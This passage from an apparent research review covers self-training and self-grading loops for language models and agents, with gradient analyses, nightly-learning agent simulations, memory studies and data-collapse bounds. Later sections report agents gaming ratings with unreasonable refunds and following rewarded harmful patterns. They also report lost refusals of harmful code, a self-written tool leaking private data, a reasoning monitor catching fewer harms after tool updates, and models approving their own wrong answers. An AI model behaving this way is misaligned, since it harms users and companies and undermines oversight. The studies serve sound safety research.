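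Suppose 20 of the 100 labels are wrong, and each adds an error one unit long at right angles to the signal. Unrelated errors add up to about 4.5 units, while errors in a shared direction add up to 20. With 10,000 prompts and 2,000 wrong labels, the signal grows to 10,000 units, unrelated errors to about 45, and shared errors to 2,000. Unrelated errors therefore fall from 4.5% of the signal to 0.45%, while shared (coherent) errors stay at 20%.

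Real signals are much less uniform. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If B arrows of length one have an average pairwise cosine of ρ, their sum has length

√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

For the model Qwen3-4B-Base, training on true answers gave a ρ of 0.022 on prompts where the vote was right. One hundred arrows with this ρ add up to a length of about 18, compared with 10 for unrelated arrows, but 10,000 add up to about 1,490, compared with 100. In three models, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared part of the signal overtook the rest at between 37 and 66 prompts.

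### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G be the update from true answers and G′ the update from the model's own votes. The researchers split the difference into two parts:

G′ = (1 − β)G + E.

Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the correct update that is missing. Misdirection, E, is the part of the new update at right angles to the correct one. Shrinkage works like a lower learning rate, so the model improves more slowly but in the right direction. Misdirection turns the model away from that direction. If E is R times as long as G, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

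(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²).

After 20 steps of training on votes, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24, so the two updates were about 14 degrees apart.

Random label flips shrink the expected training update but don't change its direction, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and random errors flip 30% of these rewards. A correct answer now earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the gap between them is 0.4 instead of 1. The training method compares each attempt with the average for the same prompt, so only the gap matters, and the expected update is 40% of its original size. In general, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε. At 50% the expected update is zero, and beyond that training favours wrong answers.

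### Measurements on five models

Two updates from true answers also differ if they come from different prompts, so a fair test has to allow for that. Wilson and colleagues split the prompts into halves and compared the true-answer update from one half with both the true-answer update and the vote update from the other. They used these comparisons to estimate what the cosine would be without the variation between prompts.

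| Model | True answers vs true answers | Votes vs true answers | Estimated cosine without prompt variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The updates from votes matched those from true answers about as well as two updates from true answers matched each other. (Estimates of a cosine can exceed 1, even though the cosine itself cannot.) The result is less certain for the Llama models, whose 95% confidence intervals for the cosine reach down to 0.92 (an angle of about 23 degrees) and 0.94.

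The researchers then corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. In one, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule, taking points from the longest correct answers and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the estimated cosine similarity between each corrupted update and the uncorrupted one.

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
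|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 20% of rewards flipped, random errors did not change the direction of the update, while errors that followed the rule turned it by about 73 degrees. With 30% flipped, errors that followed the rule turned it by more than 90 degrees, so it pointed slightly away from the correct update. The figure for random errors at 30% is the least reliable, and the researchers give no confidence interval for it.

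Full training runs mostly agree with this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning. The formula gives the average update, and a model can still fail because of the noise around that average.

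### Why training on true answers still ends ahead

Wilson and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same prompts in the same order, one on votes and one on true answers. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy on 500 problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, but to 84.5% after training on true answers. So training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting.

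After training on votes, the model correctly answered 13 of 66 difficult problems that its majority vote had previously gotten wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. It had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

Doubling the batch from 256 to 512 prompts did not clearly close the gap, so noise within each step is probably not the main cause. Errors may instead build up across steps. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for updates from true answers. This small agreement could matter in a long run. If it persisted for 1,000 steps, errors one unit long would add up to about 176 units, compared with 32 if they were unrelated.

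Freezing the labeller also has a drawback. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the model's answers using votes from the original model. The majority vote was correct on 33% of prompts, nearly matching the 35% for current votes, but the labels produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes.

The training runs used a single Qwen model and lasted 26 steps, and Qwen models can be unusually easy to improve. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths test when trained with random rewards and 29.1 when trained with true ones. Researchers disagree about why.

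### Training on one problem again and again

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang analyse the opposite case, in which a model trains repeatedly on a single problem, so no other prompts can outweigh a wrong label. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt gives the same answer, which favours whichever answer is already most common. Exploration is anything in training that keeps the model's answers varied. Here it pulls the probabilities of all the answers towards equality, with strength c.

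With n possible answers, the model always ends up favouring one answer if c is below 1/n, and always ends up spread evenly across the answers if c is above n/(4(n − 1)). Between these values, both outcomes are stable, and the starting point determines which one the model reaches. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 10/36 (about 0.278).

To see where the model settles, let M be the probability of the leading answer and suppose the other nine are equally likely. The reward and the exploration balance when

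c = (10/9) × M(1 − M),

or when all ten answers have a probability of 10%. Some of these balance points are stable and others are not.

| Strength c | Where the model can settle |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | One answer at 95% |
| 0.20 | One answer at 76%, or all ten at 10% |
| 0.30 | All ten at 10% |

At c = 0.20 the equation has a second solution, M = 24%, which is a tipping point. A leading answer that starts at 20% falls back to 10%, and one that starts at 30% climbs to 76%. Stopping a leading answer therefore takes less exploration early on. An exploration strength of about 0.18 is enough when the answer is at 20%, but once it reaches 50%, the strength has to exceed 0.278.

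The boundaries also depend on the reward. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, they are 0.363 and 0.766, so a setting that works for the simpler reward could be far too weak for majority voting.

Exploration of this kind can keep a correct minority answer available, but it can't make that answer the most probable one. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 25%. To overtake the wrong answer, the right one would first have to become equally probable. But the reward and the exploration apply the same rule to every answer, so two equally probable answers would change by the same amount and remain equal, and the order of the answers never changes. Correcting a wrong majority requires something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a checker or the influence of other problems.

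### What exploration costs

Hwang and Hwang tested exploration in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by supplementing the majority-vote reward with a bonus for rare answers. They used 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of the problems where it had started out uncertain. With the bonus, it did so on at most 1.9% of them.

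| | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that were correct | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Problems with a correct answer among 32 attempts | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when another model picked from 32 attempts | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but removed most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, which had started at 35.4% before training. The untrained model scored highest on the last test, at 60.3%, so the bonus reduced the damage that training did to the pool of answers but didn't make the pool better than it was before training.

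A bonus for rare answers can fail just because it is added at the wrong point in the calculation. Suppose seven of eight attempts agree. The bonus is b times the negative logarithm of an answer's share, which is 2.08b for the eighth attempt and 0.13b for each of the others. The vote gives each of the seven a one-point lead, so the rare answer scores higher only if 1.95b is more than 1, or b is above about 0.51. A common training method then divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.33 for the vote rewards here. This turns the one-point lead into about three points. A bonus added after the division needs a b above about 1.55 to overcome that lead. In the experiment, a bonus with b = 0.6 prevented collapse when the researchers added it before the division and failed when they added it afterwards.

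### Varied prompts, repeated prompts and shared habits

The two analyses are compatible because unrelated errors mostly cancel, while repeated errors add up. If each error has a size of 1 unit, unrelated errors from 100 different prompts combine to about 10 units. If one prompt returns 100 times with the same wrong vote, the errors point in nearly the same direction and can add up to almost 100 units. A misconception can make errors add up even when no prompt is repeated. For example, a model that treats division as always making a number smaller may go wrong on every problem that involves dividing by a fraction, and training on its votes will reward the same mistake each time.

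Experiments with artificial noise can miss this effect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes tests that redraw the noise each time a prompt returns, so a reward that was wrong in one pass is usually right in the next. The paper notes that these tests do not represent errors that a verifier keeps making on the same prompts. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead used a model's wrong answers as labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered average accuracy on five maths tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

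Varied prompts are not always safer, though. In the experiments by He and colleagues, majority-vote training was stable on small sets of problems but not on large ones, which seems to contradict the idea that errors cancel in large numbers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation, using a model in which every problem has two possible answers, A and B. The preference between them combines a part specific to that problem with a habit that affects all problems, such as a slight bias towards A. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so its own preference strengthens more slowly, but the shared habit can grow as fast as before because every problem reinforces it.

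At first these pushes cancel, because half the problems lean towards A and half towards B. With a vote over three attempts, the average push towards A is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of A. If p is 60% on half the problems and 40% on the rest, the pushes are 0.048 in each direction. Now suppose chance raises these probabilities to 65% and 45%. The push towards A grows to 0.068 while the push towards B shrinks to 0.025, so the habit gets stronger. If chance instead raises probabilities of 95% and 5% to 96% and 6%, the push towards B (0.050) exceeds the push towards A (0.035), so the habit weakens. A shared bias therefore grows when the model is undecided on many problems and shrinks when it is confident.

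In one set of simulations, 80% of the initial majorities were correct and the critical size was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its starting level when there were fewer problems than that, but when there were more, the model gave the same answer to every problem and accuracy fell to 50%.

Ding also trained a small neural network to say which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built so that shared pushes cancelled out never collapsed, and adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. A bonus that kept the two answers equally common overall stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the sums. The theory also underestimated the risk in places. In one condition where it predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language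 models, so this is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the threshold that He and colleagues found.

The runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* may have been too short for such a habit to grow. Varied prompts protect a model from errors specific to each prompt, but much less from a habit that it applies on every prompt.

### Sensors, flattery and length

Averaging more readings from a sensor reduces random error but not a constant bias. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar distinction by training two small language models on sums with three to six decimal numbers. Moderate random errors in the rewards delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker instead accepted near misses, accuracy rose but levelled off too low, because by about step 50 almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass.

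Egashira and colleagues next halved the accepted range, so the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the first one, but training ended with worse results, especially for one of the models. They suggest that the models learned from the one-sided range to guess consistently too high or too low. The two-sided range also did some harm, since the models could learn to rely on it. Errors cancel only if they are unrelated to anything the model can learn to do.

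User ratings contain some errors that cancel and some that don't. Accidental clicks are close to random, and some differences in taste partly cancel, as when one user wants short answers and another wants detail. A liking for flattery doesn't cancel if most users share it, because the model can flatter people on any subject. Adding more users would then make the average rating more precise without removing the bias.

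Wilson and colleagues measured a reward model that favours certain kinds of answer, including confident ones, though they did not measure flattery. Its updates on maths problems had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct updates, an angle of about 11 degrees, so the model being trained would move about 0.19 units sideways for each unit in the right direction. That may be acceptable at first, but the sideways push may continue after the model has learned most of what it can from the useful part of the signal. Further training would then mostly move the model sideways.

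A judge that favours length is an even clearer case, since a model can lengthen or shorten almost any answer. When Wilson and colleagues used response length alone as the reward, the cosine was −0.415, so the update pointed well away from the correct one. Correcting for length can help a lot, but not always. With a reward based on the model's confidence, the correction raised the cosine from 0.536 to 0.959 for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it for the two Llama models, from 0.855 to 0.786 and from 0.883 to 0.756.

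Adding more judges helps only if their biases differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent ones. In another study they cite, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and the models in training learned to exploit six of the biases within 68 to 478 steps.

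## What happens when an agent learns on the job for months?

Most of the self-grading experiments ran for a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. An assistant on someone's phone might train a little every night for years. Kongsilp simulated nightly training in 127 runs, called lives, most of which lasted between 14 days and a year. The lives differed mainly in who or what chose which of the day's attempts the agent learned from.

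### Working by day, training by night

Each agent is a small language model from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. The agent attempts 30 tasks a day. A judge accepts some of the attempts as lessons, and at night the adapter trains on those and on recent lessons from earlier days. Regular exams on separate tasks measure progress.

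Most lives take place in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The agent reads a request, searches the shop and buys something. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well the purchase matches the request, and a score below 50 counts as a failure. The first experiment compared four judges over two weeks, using the smaller model.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average exam score on day 14 |
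|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give, read without error | 41.6 |
| The agent itself | Its own review of the attempt | 27.0 |
| The agent, with feedback | The same review, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | – | 14.2 |

The agents mostly learned to finish the purchase. Before training, they bought something on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. When their attempts were judged by the true outcome, they bought something on 99% of tasks by day 14, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before.

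The agents that judged themselves also learned quickly. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, while agents judged by the true outcome averaged 62. A week later, every self-judged life had fallen below its day-7 score. In a year-long test of self-judging with feedback, five lives peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14 and finished the year at 5. A single life judged by the true outcome finished at 61.

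Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including two that froze what earlier training had learned, but none stopped the decline. The agents' mistaken lessons are one likely cause, since 17% to 47% of the attempts they accepted were failures. But the lives with more failures among their lessons did not clearly end up worse than the other self-judged lives. The comparison with agents judged by the true outcome is also imperfect, because those agents never retried a rejected attempt and trained on the difference between the two attempts, as agents with other judges could.

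### Polite thanks for failed work

The fifth judge is a frozen model that reads the user's request and reaction but not the agent's work. In its first version, users reacted plainly to the result. The judge accepted at most seven lessons per life in two weeks, yet four of the five lives reached scores between 34 and 59.

Then Kongsilp made the users more realistic. When the agent bought nothing, half of them gave up, often politely. Under a second version of the frozen judge, two lives did well, but three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one of those three, a shopper asked for men's loafers and the agent bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score, so the agent trained on the failed attempt.

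A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. At the start, about 80% of attempts end without a purchase, so 30 tasks produce about 12 users who give up. In a later test, the second version mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval. At that rate it would accept about two such failures on the first night, when the agent has few real successes to learn from. An agent that has learned not to buy then produces almost nothing but failures, which give the judge more chances to make the same mistake. (Lives "collapse" in this study when they score 3 or less, which in practice means that the agent has nearly stopped buying.)

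The third version checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result before checking whether the verdict is good. It misclassified only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as approval, but it identified fewer real acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The test was not fully independent, because the guide used to build the third version contained an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's farewell.

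Four of the five lives under this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 for the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after learning on the first night from a single reply that politely gave up. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30, and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the level of self-judging.

Their lessons had stayed mostly correct, with failures making up no more than 10%. But they received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 under the true-outcome judge. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, although the lives under the first version kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, but has not run the test.

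### Customers who cannot see the result

WebShop's simulated users know whether the purchase was right. To see what happens when they don't, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. Success depends on the final state of the company's database, which the customer never sees. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and sincerely thanked it even though it hadn't completed the job.

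The frozen judge interpreted such reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on the exam fell from 23% to 4%.

Even a judge that distinguishes success from failure fairly well can select mostly failures as training data when successes are rare. In a test before any training, the judge accepted 50% of the successful retail conversations and 6% of the failed ones. At these rates, if the agent succeeds in 10 of 100 conversations, the judge accepts 5 successes and 5.4 failures on average. If the agent gets worse and succeeds in only 5, the judge accepts 2.5 successes and 5.7 failures, so its selections become less reliable, with almost 70% of them failures, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. On airline tasks the judge did worse, accepting 6% of successes and 30% of failures. This may be partly because the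 agent should refuse some airline customers' requests.

Learning from true outcomes also lowered the larger model's overall score here, from 23% to 13%. An agent that learns only from its successes gets most of its lessons from tasks it can already do, and nearly three quarters of this model's correct lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on phone tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This result is tentative because it comes from only three lives and small exams.

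### How much do the failed lessons explain?

Across 97 of the two-week WebShop lives, agents with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam (rank correlation −0.81). Without the lives judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. Some of this is circular, because an agent that has already collapsed can only supply failures.

The first night gives better evidence, because all the agents start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a frozen judge, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3, and none of the other 13 ended in that range.

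These results come from one author, who used models much smaller than those in commercial assistants. A larger model may judge itself better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in WebShop. Most conditions had only three to five lives, and pressing the buy button may be a skill that is unusually easy to gain and lose. The data and code are public, so others can check and extend the work.

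### Agents that learn by keeping notes

Many agents built on larger models learn without changing any weights. They store records of past tasks, or lessons drawn from them, and the software adds relevant ones to the prompt for a new task. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that personal assistants and coding agents can now accumulate such material over days or weeks. This material takes the place of retraining, so a wrong label on an old attempt can still affect later ones.

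*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own mistakes when they grade answers for storage in memory. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. Asking other models to regrade the answers helped little, because they made many of the same mistakes. When three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence was much more accurate.

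The researchers then followed an agent that writes database queries, using 1,534 questions. They estimated that it would get 32% of the questions wrong if all the notes it trusted were correct. When it graded its own answers, it approved 76% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, it would therefore store about 24 wrong ones and 61 right ones as trusted notes, so 28% of those notes would be wrong.

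But wrong notes cause new errors. At the measured rate, if 28% of the notes are wrong, the error rate rises from 32% to about 43%. The next set of trusted notes is then 39% wrong, and the share of wrong notes eventually levels off at about 45%. The observed share was 42%, much closer to this predicted level than to the 28% expected without feedback.

Keeping notes still helped a little overall. Accuracy was 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with self-graded notes. It rose to 56.9% when the system stopped relying on suspicious notes, such as those whose query crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the notes it flagged were wrong. These figures are averages of only two runs.

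### Correct grades, wrong lessons

An agent can also draw a bad lesson from a correctly graded attempt. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the true outcome of each web-browsing task before it wrote its notes. Notes written with one well-known method raised its success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, a gain too small to rule out chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the notes lowered the success rate by 4.5 points.

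The usual task order happens to run roughly from easy to hard, but real users would not bring tasks in that order. Some notes also recommended programming interfaces, which the agent could not use because it had only a browser. Giving the note-writing model more information about the tasks and the browser recovered 31% of the loss.

Agents also sometimes succeed by luck. In *Hippo* (2026), a judge model flagged 412 attempts that seemed to have passed a benchmark by chance. In 192 of them, the agent had given no final answer to a question whose reference answer included "N/A". An agent that stores such attempts as good examples may learn to give up, much as the WebShop agents did.

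### Fewer refusals, more refunds

Notes can also make an agent less safe while it gets better at its work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests with an empty memory, but 54.4% with its own strategies in the prompt. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Any long coding advice in the prompt might have caused some of the drop in refusals.

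In another test, a customer-service agent stored its simulated conversations and the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had started to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is objective drift without any change to the weights, since the agent now pursued high ratings at the company's expense.

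Shao and colleagues also wrote histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the rewarded pattern against someone's interests in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the histories. In a medical example, the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. The test measures how readily models follow such patterns, but it can't show how often the patterns arise in use because the researchers wrote the histories.

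Changes to the weights caused a slower decline. Models that trained on coding problems they had made up gradually became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. A computer-use agent that had trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

### Agents that rewrite their own rules and tools

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an improvement on one task causes harm on a later one. Their simulated personal assistant can search a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences of tasks, the assistant first handles ordinary requests and may update one part of itself (its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools). The researchers then freeze the assistant and give it tasks that it can complete safely. They give the same tasks to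 a copy that never updated itself.

The experiment used three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The agents that updated themselves completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. The updated agents also behaved unsafely on 43.9% of those tasks, while the unchanged copies never did.

That contrast overstates the usual difference, because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the updated agent failed. Across every version the search tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). Even these figures may favour the copies somewhat, since the search targeted failures in the updated agents.

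Updates to tools were the most dangerous. Agents behaved unsafely on 55.8% of the final tasks after these updates, compared with 38.8% after updates to instructions and 37.1% after updates to memory. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request. Every later task that used the tool could expose private information, even if the agent's reasoning looked sound.

A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning blocked 70.9% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of safe ones. When the agent had updated its tools, the monitor blocked only 54.8% of harmful outputs.

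### Keeping bad lessons out

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. When Shao and colleagues did this with the coding agent, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for a model that had trained itself raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) argues that deleting a bad rule from an agent's memory may not remove its effects. The memory also holds records of what the agent did while following the rule, and the agent may later infer the same rule from them. The paper's system therefore keeps the records but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. In all nine comparisons, across three models and three sets of tasks, it beat a system that stored its rules. With Qwen3-Coder-Next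 on simulated science tasks, it succeeded 52.6% of the time, compared with 34.0% for the system that stored rules. Mistakes can still persist through the records.

Another option is to test a lesson before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that tries each lesson on tasks where it should help, on similar tasks where it might not apply, and on tasks the agent can already do. Only 3.6% of the lessons the system stored were harmful. But every trial needs a reliable check of whether the agent succeeded, which an assistant in everyday use often lacks.

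Strict selection can also slow learning at first. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), an agent that stored only carefully selected attempts initially did worse than one with error-free records, but overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. This result is more encouraging than the slow decline of the WebShop agents with few lessons, but this agent kept its examples in memory and never retrained.

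A frozen judge can do better if it has access to more than the user's reaction. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write its own checks from public documents before starting work, then froze them. On tasks from τ²-bench, the checks test the resulting database, which the customers in Kongsilp's experiment could not see. If an attempt fails, the agent tries once more, and the system keeps the second attempt only if it does better on the checks.

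Without human labels, this method scored 6.0 points above the plain agent across τ²-bench and a set of coding tasks (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 12.3). Adjusting the checks using ten tasks graded by a simulated expert raised the gain to 8.0 points. The checks rejected many correct attempts but passed few wrong ones. They did not reliably help with airline tasks, and the judge was still the same model as the agent.

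Most of the benefit seems to have come from the second attempt. Removing it lowered the success rate by 7.8 points, with a drop in all five repeats of the experiment. Removing the memory lowered the success rate in three repeats and raised it in the other two.

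## How much trusted data keeps a loop stable?

Most operators can't keep every bad label out of a loop, but they can dilute the bad labels with trusted ones, which measure the target directly and come from a source the system can't affect. Trusted labels are expensive, so operators need to know how few are enough. Taori and Hashimoto answer this question for a simple loop that adds m human labels and k model labels to a growing data set each round.

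### The likeliest label or a random draw

In a photo-tagging example where "nurse" tags outnumber "doctor" tags two to one, a model that always picks the more likely tag pushes the share of nurses towards 100%. Human tags limit the rise. If people correctly tag 1,000 pictures a round and the model tags 4,000, each round adds about 667 + 4,000 = 4,667 "nurse" tags out of 5,000, and the share approaches 93%. A model that tags at random in the original proportions keeps the share at 67% on average.

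Calibration error, δ, measures how far a model shifts the labels in this way. For any statistic of the labels, such as the share that read "nurse", it is the largest average gap between the statistic's value in the model's labels and its value in the training data, across all possible mixes of labels in that data. A perfect random sampler has an error of zero, while the always-nurse model has an error of at least one third.

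### The stability bound

Taori and Hashimoto prove that, however many rounds the loop runs, the average bias of the model's labels is at most

(m + k)/m × δ.

Bias here means the gap between the statistic in the model's labels and its true value.

To see why, let b be the bias already in the data. A model trained on those data has a bias of at most b + δ, so a round of k model labels adds at most kδ to the total excess over b. Human labels have no bias, so m of them subtract mb. The two amounts are equal when b = kδ/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the formula.

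With an error of 0.02 and 4,000 model labels a round, 1,000 human labels cap the bias at 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. Halving the human labels to 500 raises the cap to 9 × 0.02 = 0.18.

A loop that keeps all its data approaches the cap slowly. If it starts with 50,000 human labels and adds 1,000 human and 4,000 model labels each round, the bias can reach only about 0.05 after 90 rounds. If it trains on just the latest 5,000 labels, the cap is still 0.10, but the bias can pass 0.09 within ten rounds.

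With no human labels, the formula divides by zero and gives no upper limit on the bias, but this doesn't prove that the bias diverges. By the same reasoning, a loop that starts with human data and then adds only model labels can reach a bias of about 0.07 by the time its data set has grown tenfold. The limit keeps rising as the data set grows further, but the actual bias may stay well below it.

### Three experiments

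The first test used small photos, half of them of dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of photos the classifier labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Accuracy improved in both cases because the data set grew.

Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly often behave like samplers, which may explain why this classifier is stable even though it always picks the likeliest label. Such networks memorise a mixture of labels for similar pictures, and their guesses on new pictures are mixed too. Researchers have observed this in image classifiers, but it remains a conjecture.

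The second test used pictures of activities such as cooking, and the model had to name the people and objects in them. In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, this figure rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. The extra human labels made little difference because the calibration error was large. An error of 0.20 gives a cap of 0.40 even when half the new labels are human, and 70% plus 40 points is more than 100%, so the cap did not limit the rise. In activities with mostly men, the model moved towards labelling everyone as a man.

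In the third test, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences from a collection with many toxic passages. One version chose each word at random from the more likely candidates. The other used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. After 13 rounds with 80% model-written text, toxicity was unchanged at 14.5% with random choices and had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. The original data were 23% toxic, so beam search had moved further from them, though most people would welcome the lower toxicity.

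Beam search also filled the text with quotation marks. The average number per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for random draws. The increase with beam search even exceeded the calculated bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated the calibration error from the first model alone, and such an estimate can be too low. (An operator who estimates it from a small audit should allow for this.)

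They then trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it would overfit and behave more like a sampler. The final count of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became much worse at predicting unfamiliar text, and 25% of its five-token sequences were copied from the training data, up from 11%. The drop in quotation marks supports the theory, but few developers would want to use this remedy.

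### Replacing old data or adding to it

The bound limits the average bias over many runs, but a single run can still drift by chance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies this drift in loops where each model trains only on the previous model's output. Rare cases disappear first. If an item has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time, and when that happens, a model that reproduces the sample exactly will never generate the item again. Variety keeps shrinking until one output remains.

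Even a perfect sampler fails this way. Suppose the photo service retrains each round on only its latest 300 tags. It will eventually tag everyone as a nurse, with probability two thirds, or everyone as a doctor, with probability one third. The average bias over many runs is zero, so a calibration error of zero doesn't rule out this failure.

Keeping the old data almost removes this problem. When each round's tags replace the old data, the share of nurses typically differs from the true share by about 25 percentage points after 100 rounds. If the service instead starts with 300 correctly tagged pictures, adds 300 sampled tags each round and keeps them all, the typical difference never exceeds about 2 points. Each new batch is a smaller part of the whole than the one before, so its random error matters less.

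Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove a similar result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples per round and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. After n rounds, the expected error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

if new data replace old data, and at most

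σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6

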